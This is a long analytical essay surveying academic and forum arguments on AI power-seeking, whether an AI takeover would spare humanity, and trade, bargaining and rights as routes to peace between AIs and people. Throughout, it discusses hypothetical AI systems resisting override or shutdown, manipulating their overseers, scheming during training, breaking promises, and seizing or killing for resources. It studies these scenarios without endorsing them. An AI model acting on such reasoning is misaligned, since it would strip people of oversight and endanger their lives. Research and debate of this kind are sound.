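This problem mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. But whether the agent would try for it depends on what it expects if it doesn't. Suppose its favourite outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt leaves it with 0. An agent that expects 0.5 from doing nothing should try if its chance of success is above 50 per cent, but one that expects 0.95 should try only if its chance is above 95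 per cent. Tarsney therefore finds convergence more informative about a superhuman AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about AIs in a world of many agents where none has a realistic chance of it.

Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would each defer if another suggested something different, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other, so an AI's pursuit of power would threaten people mainly if its goals conflicted with theirs.

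### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the last of these three claims, while its defenders mostly support the first:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

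Money is useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain. So Goal Realization can be true of money without leading to robbery. The step from Goal Realization to catastrophe is even larger, since hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity and most people find the prospect unappealing.

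An AI that disempowered people would have to either give far too little weight to the harm of doing so, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting", or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm, which he calls "rapid swamping". Suppose disempowerment should count as −1,000. An agent that underweights it at −1 would accept it for a gain of 2. If an agent counts it correctly but gains 1 from every paperclip, 1,001 paperclips would swamp the harm.

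Thorstad expects some misalignment but doubts it will become this severe. He discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models do not read instructions as crudely as Russell's machine. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable AI would want, because a system can know what people think is wrong without caring about it. Thorstad also notes that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity probably wouldn't tell us.

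In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds a similar gap by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin defends a probabilistic account, on which an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire vast resources rather than none, but this would be dangerous only if those were the agent's only choices. Similarly, almost any goal gives a man a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, but that is no reason to avoid him, because he has other things to eat.

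The argument for danger depends on the claim that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire vast resources rather than moderate ones. Sharadin says this is false, because someone with a dollar is as likely to be able to buy a stick of gum as someone with a million. That seems right for small errands, but it is less reassuring about open-ended projects such as Soares's probes to other galaxies, where more energy always helps. The argument therefore depends on how many of an AI's goals would be open-ended, which nobody can find out by listing possible goals.

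### A defence that does not count goals

Thorstad's criticisms show that the arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, but their conclusion could still be true. The danger also does not have to be probable to matter. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The bank example is reassuring because we have good reason to think that Thorstad has scruples. To be equally reassured about an AI, we would need evidence that training gives it similarly strong scruples.

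*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that AIs with many different goals would have a reason to resist human control, without assuming how likely each goal is. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that people will override it, by shutting it down or changing its goal, and that it would then lose 40 points of whatever it values. This possibility lowers its expected total by 2 points, whether the points come from paperclips or cancer cures. Other things being equal, the AI would gain by making an override less likely. Clark limits the argument to agents that treat their goals as settled and do not expect an override to correct their mistakes. An agent that is unsure what it should be doing may prefer to leave people in charge.

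This matters for Thorstad's argument because the AI could value human welfare and still have this incentive. It would have no reason to kill people, but it could influence the few people able to override it, or make itself indispensable. Suppose it wants to maximise the total welfare of eight billion people, and manipulating 800 overseers would harm only those 800. Even a small gain for everyone else could outweigh harm to one person in ten million. In Clark's limiting case, humanity formally keeps its authority but can never use it. An AI that cared about welfare but not about human control would meet Thorstad's definition of catastrophic underweighting. But it would be far less strange than a paperclip maximiser, and developers might build one while trying to do good.

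Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction. If manipulating the overseers would lose the AI 3 points, it would not be worth doing to save 2. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a wide range of agents to have an incentive to resist human control, but it does not show how likely any of them would be to act on it.

### From a share of goals to a probability

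To turn a share of possible goals into a probability, we need to know how likely each goal is. The usual shortcut is the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

Thorstad shows this with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. The agent does things like count sheep there and can never leave. In the earlier example, suppose the first door leads to ten such states instead of one. There are now 13 end states, and the highest number lands behind the first door in 10 out of every 13 permutations. Adding these harmless states has raised the share of the orbit that favours the first door from 25 per cent to 77 per cent.

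Defenders of the counting argument could accept that most AIs would go to Dreamland, but then we could make them safe by building one. They could instead say that a clever AI would value all the sheep-counting states about equally because they are so similar. This second reply is more sensible, but it also undermines the original count, because if ten ways of counting sheep are really one possibility, then the library, the garden and the workshop may also be just one possibility, "staying on".

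Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a single distribution over all goals, because their theorem holds within every orbit. But getting from three-quarters of an orbit to a 75 per cent probability requires treating every permutation as equally likely. Thorstad points out that this is a poor way to predict his own behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he had a 50 per cent chance of becoming one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

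Training makes some goals more likely than others. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 possible goals would give an AI reason to take power. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the probability of getting one of those 999 is 99.9 per cent. If training makes the one safe goal 999 times as likely as each of the others, the probability falls to 50 per cent, and if it makes the safe goal a million times as likely, the probability is about 0.1 per cent. But if training rewarded an AI for finishing long tasks even when this harmed others, goals that give it reason to take power could be more common in trained AIs than they are among all possible goals.

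A commenter on Gallow's draft concluded that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is malign. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) came closer to studying that distribution than they would have by counting every conceivable goal. According to Clark, they considered only goals that fit an agent's training, and argued that an agent with such a goal would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But many goals can fit the same training, and they did not test which ones an AI ends up with.

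None of this shows that AIs will be safe. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* similarly cautions that rejecting a counting argument for scheming (an AI hiding its real aims during training) removes a common reason to expect scheming but does not prove it impossible. The probability could still be high or low, and estimating it would require the kind of evidence Gallow asks for, about which desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

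## How cheaply could an AI spare people, and would a little concern be enough?

After a takeover, an AI might leave people alive even if it cared about them only very slightly, because it would gain so little by killing them. Christiano makes this argument in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, and guesses that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. Almost any preference about whether people live or die would outweigh that gain in atoms and sunlight. Christiano therefore thinks Soares should have argued about whether an AI would care a tiny amount about people.

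### The cost of waiting

Keeping humans alive would mainly slow an AI down. Industry built at full speed would wreck the climate, so the AI would have to build more slowly or put some effort into protecting people. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

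How much an AI would have to give up to spare people also depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks it could avoid catastrophic damage to the Earth by giving up less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. It could give up less by letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters. It would give up the least, perhaps a trillionth or less, by transferring people's minds into computers and preserving only those.

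These figures are guesses, but we can check them against a published estimate of how quickly the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion of that volume.

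| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| One hour | 1 in 44 trillion |
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion |
| One million years | 1 in 5,000 |

Delays of a month and a year both fall within Christiano's range, and even a year's delay would lose the AI less than Greenblatt's billionth. Ord finds that the shares lost are much the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. The estimate assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. It also leaves out other civilisations. If aliens were spreading too, an AI that waited would lose more, because it might find some galaxies already taken.

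The loss from delay is enormous in absolute terms. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses three galaxies, so a month would lose about a quarter of one. But the AI could give up the whole Solar System forever and lose only one star out of at least 10²¹. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion, for leaving a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth, is a share of the Sun's output. As a share of the AI's total energy, it would shrink to almost nothing once the AI had other stars. The Solar System matters to the AI mainly at the start, when it has nothing else to build with.

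### How much concern would be enough?

Suppose an AI works out its utility like this:

utility = share of the reachable universe it gets + w × (1 if humanity survives, 0 if it does not)

If the AI kills everyone and starts immediately, it gets the full share and a utility of 1. If it waits a month so that people survive, it gets 1 − 1/60,000,000,000 + w, where w is the utility it gets from their survival. It therefore spares people if w is greater than one part in 60 billion. Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so one part in 60 billion would be about $1,700 a year from all of humanity combined. If each extra galaxy were worth less to the AI than the one before, as extra money is to most people, an even smaller w would be enough.

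But an AI can care about people and still not care enough to spare them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1, and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. The reader expected such an AI to slow its industry down a little to keep people alive. However, if there are 10²¹ stars within reach, the low end of Ord's range, the AI loses more than 6,000 of them with every second of delay. It would give up the Solar System for us, but it would wait only about 20 minutes. To wait a month, it would have to value each living person at more than two stars, or more than 200 at the high end of Ord's range.

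The calculation also leaves out any danger people would pose to the AI. If sparing them gave it a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, its expected loss would be 60 times the loss from the month's delay. On Christiano's figures, even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep that risk far below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. In a comment on the same essay, the researcher Carl Shulman adds that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would require few resources compared with keeping that human alive. This seems plausible for an AI that is securely in charge, as the calculation assumes.

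### Why an AI might care a little

People spend far more than one part in 60 billion of their resources on things they barely care about. Christiano's examples include protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that we are fairly sure don't exist. AIs may have similarly mixed preferences, because training does not produce a single simple goal. It would also be natural for an AI to have some preference about humanity, since people created it and it has interacted with them. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident that an AI would not care about people at all.

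*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* suggests that an AI could pick up human concerns from its training, since language models learn from text that people wrote and absorb human values along with human knowledge. But the paper is about systems that answer their users' requests, and it denies that they have any goals of their own. An AI that had taken over would have goals of its own, and might know what people value without acting on it.

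Yudkowsky and Soares address this hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the human habit of caring a little about almost anything is a quirk, possibly connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. They add that an AI that came to care about whatever its training text mentioned would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people like. Developers do try to create such a bias by rewarding models for being helpful and considerate, but people disagree about how much of it would last in a far more capable system.

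Yudkowsky makes a simpler point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares asking a superintelligence to let sunlight reach Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light, and Yudkowsky says Arnault would refuse. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in gifts of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

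Several readers objected to the example. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and another put the total at about $100 million, far more than $77. But he chose the causes himself, so this does not show that he would pay for any particular stranger. A better objection is that we would be asking to keep something we already have, not asking for a gift. One reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. On Ord's figures, the equivalent of a month's delay would cost Arnault less than $3.

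Yudkowsky answers that he meant the comparison to show that even if sparing people would take few resources, an AI with no desire to spare them still wouldn't do it. He didn't mean it to show that AIs will have no such desire. Christiano could accept this, because the small amount of resources matters in his argument only if the AI has some preference about people. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have one.

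Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, once it is highly capable and has thought its values through, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. Christiano replied that evolution did not select humans for kindness to other species, yet many humans are kind to them. Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because if ten different things each made humans a little kinder, an AI's training could easily contain a few such things.

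Christiano did find one point on the other side persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were less clever and has had little time to remove it since, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness kept reducing the AI's reward, training could eventually remove it. A preference worth one part in 60 billion would rarely reduce the reward noticeably, so there would be equally little pressure to remove it or to keep it. This evidence consists of one intelligent species and a guess about how closely machines resemble it, so I would not be confident in either direction.

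### Concern for the right thing

The calculation so far assumes that the AI cares whether the people alive today survive. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would more likely care about something slightly different. Their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes an AI that gives a little weight to all our values from one that has only some of them. The first might spare us a corner of the universe once it had satisfied its other desires, but the second might not, however strongly it held the values it had. For instance, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make everyone live through the same "best" day forever.

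An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also "edit" it to suit its other preferences, just as people who want to protect nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children or the parasites that eat their hosts alive. In the discussion beneath his essay, Soares adds that an AI that cared about something a bit like humans might build an improved copy, which he would not count as sparing us.

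One person might love an old house for its charm and be willing to knock it down to build something more charming, while another loves it because she grew up there and would accept no replacement. If an AI valued people for their traits, as the first person values the house, they would have to compete with everything else it could make from the same matter. Suppose it gives a living person a score of 5 for being cheerful and talkative, but could use the same resources to run a program that scores 500. Its concern would then give it a reason to replace the person, and more concern of the same kind would strengthen that reason. The reader who imagined the AI with the stars expected this sort of outcome, with crude simulated humans praising the AI's "amazing work" around the clock.

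As a human example, Soares said in the exchange with Christiano that he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on turning them into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano answered that most people don't help others this way. If we tried to help some weaker species and found that it hated our plan, he argued, we would try something else. He thought we would certainly notice if it objected to being killed, and that we don't need a perfect theory of someone's wishes to avoid murdering them.

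Soares still thought people's wishes would be hard to respect because they are inconsistent. People might agree to each small change an AI proposed and end up as something they would never have chosen to become. But after the exchange, he thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them, rather than kill them.

An AI might also leave people alone without being fond of them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, much as most people would not walk into a stranger's house and rearrange the furniture. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none. It would spare existing humans because they were already there, so it would not accept a facsimile in their place. The commenter expected an AI with principles like these to build them into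 any more powerful successor it designed. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, mostly expect that even the right sort of concern would not survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

The supplement lists several ways in which a wish for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish within a small budget, and someone wishes for humanity to be destroyed.
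- It builds people a small world that satisfies their spite and vengefulness as fully as their love.
- It governs them forever by the values of the 2020s.
- It steers their development until they have become something it prefers.
- It decides that all living things count nearly equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
- It digitises everyone's brains, and the first people to master their new surroundings become permanent dictators.

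Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples give good reason to think that a little concern is unlikely to bring about a wonderful future. They are weaker support for extinction, because people are still alive in several of them, though perhaps with little power over their own lives. A wider range of outcomes would keep people alive than would give them the future they would have chosen, and the calculation about delay applies to keeping them alive.

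### When a little concern fails

An impatient AI would lose far more from a delay than Ord's figure implies. The figure counts only the galaxies that an AI would lose by starting late, and assumes that it does not mind when it gets the rest. If it instead valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the value, which is 50 million times as much as Ord's figure. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research notes that impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would get less out of a universe that takes billions of years to reach, and would be more willing to accept a deal now.

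An AI would also lose far more from the delay if it were racing other AIs. Christiano notes that a few days would barely change the total the AIs get, but could greatly change each one's share. If two equal AIs each double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. It has lost a third of what it would have had, whereas a single AI would have lost one part in 60 billion. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, so Greenblatt lists a race as a danger only if they cannot coordinate.

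In a race, keeping people alive would also take more resources. One of Yudkowsky's readers distinguishes between caring a little and caring enough. While the Earth is intact, an AI doesn't have to supply people with air, food or a mild climate. Once machines are rapidly taking the planet apart, someone has to make these things, which is complicated, and an AI willing to spend a dollar on a person's survival will not buy that person a space habitat.

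An AI could have much stronger reasons to kill before it has secured its position. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a conflict with humanity, and could raise this to 91 per cent by releasing a plague. That one percentage point is worth a hundredth of everything it hopes to gain, or 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. A faint concern for people would not change that decision. Christiano worries about weak AIs for this reason, though a weak AI may also need people. Greenblatt suggests that it might kill fewer of them to keep its human allies for a while. Even a failed takeover attempt could kill a great many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from trying.

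The calculation also treats the Earth as a tiny amount of matter like any other. An AI that wanted the Earth in particular, for instance as Christiano's giant data centre, would lose what it most wanted by leaving it to us, even if it had plenty of matter elsewhere. It might still move people into shelters or upload them if it cared enough.

An AI that cared a little about people could still neglect to spare them. Greenblatt says people and organisations almost never get round to priorities that are extremely small and unrelated to the rest of their work, however little effort they take. For a foundation that spends a billion dollars a year, one part in 60 billion is less than two cents, which is less than the cost of reading a grant application. Greenblatt thinks an AI that knew it wanted people alive would probably act on that, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion may be better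 at small tasks than we are.

Finally, the AI might dislike people. If sparing them would take almost no resources, even slight ill will could be enough to make the AI decide against it. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could develop strong preferences about them that nobody intended, including some that it could satisfy only by killing them or changing them beyond recognition. Greenblatt considers this possible but fairly unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than what happens to the particular humans alive today. His reasoning also makes kindness somewhat less likely, since a wish to keep those particular humans alive is just as specific.

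## Could trade or bargaining give an AI a reason to keep people alive?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if they were more useful to it alive than dead. People already trade without caring about each other. A plumber doesn't need to be fond of her customers, as long as they pay her. Economists have long argued that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, and people often apply this argument, known as comparative advantage, to AI.

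### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 doses of a medicine in an hour, or inspect 100 pipes. A person can make one dose in an hour, or inspect 10 pipes. The AI is better at both jobs, but its lead is much larger in medicine. If it gives the person 50 doses in exchange for inspecting 10 pipes, it spends three minutes making the doses and saves the six minutes that inspecting the pipes would have taken. The person gets 50 doses for an hour's work, instead of the one they could have made. This is the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817.

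Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the law of comparative advantage to radiologists. An AI may do better to spend its computing power on thousands of scans and leave the work that needs judgement to a doctor. But the law does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that even when the law shows which task a person should do, the market wage for that task may be too low to live on.

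A person also takes up land and energy that the AI could use. Suppose the pipe inspector needs 1,000 square metres of farmland. That land receives about 10 billion joules of sunlight a day, based on Freitas's figure. Solar panels that captured a fifth of it could run 23 one-kilowatt computers day and night. If the AI runs on one such computer, the inspector's eight-hour day saves it 24 minutes of computing, while a day of sunlight on the field could power 23 days of computing. The AI would gain nearly 1,400 times as much from the field as from the inspector's work.

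Suppose the numbers were the same, but the inspector owned the field and the AI had to respect this. The inspector could then rent the field to the AI for far more than anyone earns by inspecting pipes, and buy food grown elsewhere. Ownership would protect the inspector much better than the ability to work would, and people who owned nothing would be in trouble.

Ricardo's argument assumes that neither side can take what the other has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that this assumption probably fails for a superintelligence, which could seize people's resources or force them to work. The post quotes Yudkowsky's point that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that Europeans would grow richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The land could be worth more than the labour of the people living on it.

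*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* imagines a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day and an AI that could use the same resources far more efficiently. Even if the universe lasted only one day, a one in fifty thousand chance of success would be enough for the AI to try to seize those resources. The post concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some guarantee of protection, but that comparative advantage does not provide this guarantee.

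### Ants, horses and cows

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that we would if we could talk to them. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that such a colony could clean a small cafeteria's floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes, guard crops and look for leaks inside walls.

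We can't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. If we could, even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would be a good deal for both sides. An AI could easily make us that sort of offer. But Grace accepts that ants can do many things we can't, while AIs will probably be able to do everything we can at some point. Reasoning from the ant analogy would therefore lead us to underestimate how easily we could communicate with an AI and overestimate how long we would stay useful to it.

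In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares humans with horses and cows. He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after people got cars, and that most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. He argues that we still keep cows because we can't yet turn the matter they're made of into something more useful to us, and that there may be far fewer cows if laboratories learn to grow meat well. Similarly, he expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

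Grace and Soares could both be right, but about different periods. An AI that had just taken power might need people to run mines and power stations, and Grace expects us to have niche uses for some time. Trade would then protect people until the AI had built replacements. That protection would last only if people could always do something using fewer resources than any machine the AI could build would need.

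### Ruling people instead of robbing them

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, two early writers on machine ethics, suggested that cooperation is a convergent means, useful for almost any long-term goal, because an agent does better with willing partners than with enemies. A clever agent should therefore learn to deal fairly, and might even give itself some concern for its partners so that they could trust it. This gives an AI a good reason to cooperate with anyone who is useful or dangerous, but not with people who are neither. An AI would also rewrite its goals to win people's trust only if that trust was worth more to it than what it gave up.

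Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a more careful argument for restraint. The AI in Thompson's model gives no weight to human welfare and wants the zinc that people produce. If a government can punish theft severely enough, and it is worth the government's while to do so, the AI pays for the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish and people have nowhere to go, it can take everything at once or collect a tax that leaves people a reason to keep working. It taxes them if

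δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything now, s is what it gets in each later period from people who have stopped making much, and T is the tax it collects in each period. The discount factor δ measures its patience, as the weight it gives to next period's zinc compared with this period's.

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI taxes people when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital AI to be very patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would therefore behave like a "rational autocrat" or, in the worst case, like a slave-owner who pays for healthcare and education because healthy, educated slaves produce more. Even an AI with only one chance to take the zinc might have to pay for it, because people could refuse to make more than they needed until it paid in advance.

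However, the model leaves out one of the AI's most important options: clearing people off the land and putting its own machines there. Suppose the machines would produce 60 in every later period. Taking everything then gives the AI 100 now and 60 in each later period, which is better than a tax of 40 no matter how patient the AI is. A more patient AI would have even more reason to replace people, because it would care more about the machines' future output.

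Thompson appeals to comparative advantage in a footnote. The AI might gain more by using its computing power for other work, such as designing spacecraft, and leaving the zinc mining to us. That could be true while computing power was scarce, but mining zinc does not take a superintelligence, and the AI could build simple machines to do it.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them with its pollution, and suggests that they could bribe it to stop. But if the AI needs nothing they make and can take anything they own, it is hard to see what they could offer.

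### The bargaining range

People may have more to offer an AI that is not yet sure of beating them, because a war would damage things that both sides want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard model from the study of international relations. Two sides divide a pot of resources. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole pot, but fighting destroys part of it. If p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the share that the war would destroy, the AI will accept any split that gives it at least

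p × (1 − d)

and people will agree to give it up to

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)

The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to war. Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the original resources, from fighting. Any split that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both sides than war.

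| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Range for the AI's share | Range for people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 24% to 44% | 56% to 76% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% to 92% | 8% to 28% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that if war destroys anything, there is always a range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, whatever each side's odds of winning. The width of that range equals the share of the disputed goods that war would destroy.

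Goldstein limits the argument to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to ours. He thinks the model doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The last row of the table is close to this case, but even there, people could expect about a thousandth of the pot. If the pot includes every galaxy the AI could reach, that share is far more than the AI would have to give up to spare them. A weak bargaining position would therefore be enough to keep people alive if the AI kept to the deal.

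### How deals fail

Both sides can prefer peace and still fight if they disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent while people put the AI's chance at 40 per cent. The AI then expects to get 64 per cent of the original resources by fighting, and people expect to get 48 per cent. Neither will accept less than that in a deal, and the two shares add up to 112 per cent, so no split will satisfy both. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 25 percentage points above people's estimate.

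Goldstein expects large disagreements about who would win a war between people and AIs. There has never been such a war, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. AIs can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and even their developers can't fully explain how they reach decisions. Some people may not believe that an AI could fight at all, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

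An AI could demonstrate what it can do, but proving that it could shut down the power grid would also show people which weakness to repair. Each side also has reason to bluff. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) finds that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power, even if they can write and enforce any contract.

A fast shift in power can prevent a deal even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose an AI and humans divide a pot this year and another of the same size next year. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 90 per cent chance next year. A war now would decide who gets both pots and destroy a fifth of each.

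If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of each year's pot, which adds up to 112 per cent of one pot over the two years. If they wait, the AI can offer them only 8 per cent next year, because they could expect no more than that from a war. They would then need 104 per cent of this year's pot to be no worse off, which is more than there is. So they attack, or the AI expects this and attacks first.

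Both sides would do better if the AI could credibly promise people 60 per cent each year. People would get 120 per cent of a pot over the two years instead of 112, and the AI would get 80 instead of 48. But by next year the AI would have no reason to keep its promise.

Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop a rival before it became more dangerous. AI could produce a much larger and faster shift in power, particularly if AIs helped to improve their successors. Some concessions also shift power by themselves. If an AI let people install an off-switch, they could then demand more by threatening to switch it off. Similarly, an AI that people allowed to improve itself a little could use its added power to demand more from them.

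In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence's promise would be worthless, because it probably wouldn't have anything like a human sense of honour and nobody could punish it for breaking its word. The thousandth of the pot in the last row of the table is therefore much less secure than it looks. People could demand it only while they had some chance of winning, but they would need the AI to honour the deal long after that chance had gone.

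Once a war begins, it also matters whether the two sides can keep it limited. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. With these values, each side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

Human enemies can often limit a war by agreeing, even tacitly, on an obvious line, such as a river, the treatment of civilians or the use of nuclear weapons. These lines work best when both sides have similar things to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own, their data centres may be in our cities, and biological weapons would not affect them. Goldstein therefore thinks that a war between people and AIs would be more likely to become total than a war between people.

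### Rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, proposes making peace more attractive by giving AIs something to lose. It argues that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Its simplest model has two players, humanity and one moderately powerful AI, and each can attack the other or leave it alone.

Suppose humans and AIs each get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose AIs have rights, so the two sides can trade, and this raises the payoff from peace to 5 each. Attacking a peaceful partner now yields 4 instead of 5, so neither side has a reason to attack if it expects peace. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking,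 because it gets 1 instead of 0.

Giving AIs rights could also remove some of the reasons for a war. An AI that people can retrain, replace or delete, and that keeps nothing it earns, has less to lose by rebelling. In a reply to critics of their paper on AI survival, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI's desire for power or self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe under such hostile conditions.

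Goldstein suggests other ways to make peace easier. People could measure AI capabilities better and limit how fast those capabilities grow. They could also give AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides had a border to respect. Goldstein also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea that each side publish a "price list" for attacks. In the AI version, the list might match each human city with a computer cluster.

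Trade and bargaining work best while people can still fight back or produce things the AI wants. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence requires the two sides to have somewhat comparable power, and doubt that humanity could deter vastly more powerful AIs. In the example, peace lasts because the AI gains 5 from trading and only 4 from attacking. If it became strong enough to gain 50 from an attack, the trade would no longer be enough. Property rights could make this happen sooner, because an AI that owned its earnings could spend them on more computing power.

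The proposal therefore seems most useful early on, when AIs are strong enough to do serious damage but still depend on people. It would do more in the long run if the AIs relied on the same courts to protect them from each other, since an AI that robbed people might then weaken its own claim to its property.

### Many AIs

If there were several powerful AIs, people might survive by dealing with whichever treated them best. In another version of Thompson's model, an AI can't stop people from moving to a rival's territory. If it takes everything, they leave and it loses their future output, so a patient AI takes less. This "market for theft" requires the AIs to want people's output and not to collude. Competition would not protect people if every AI preferred empty land.

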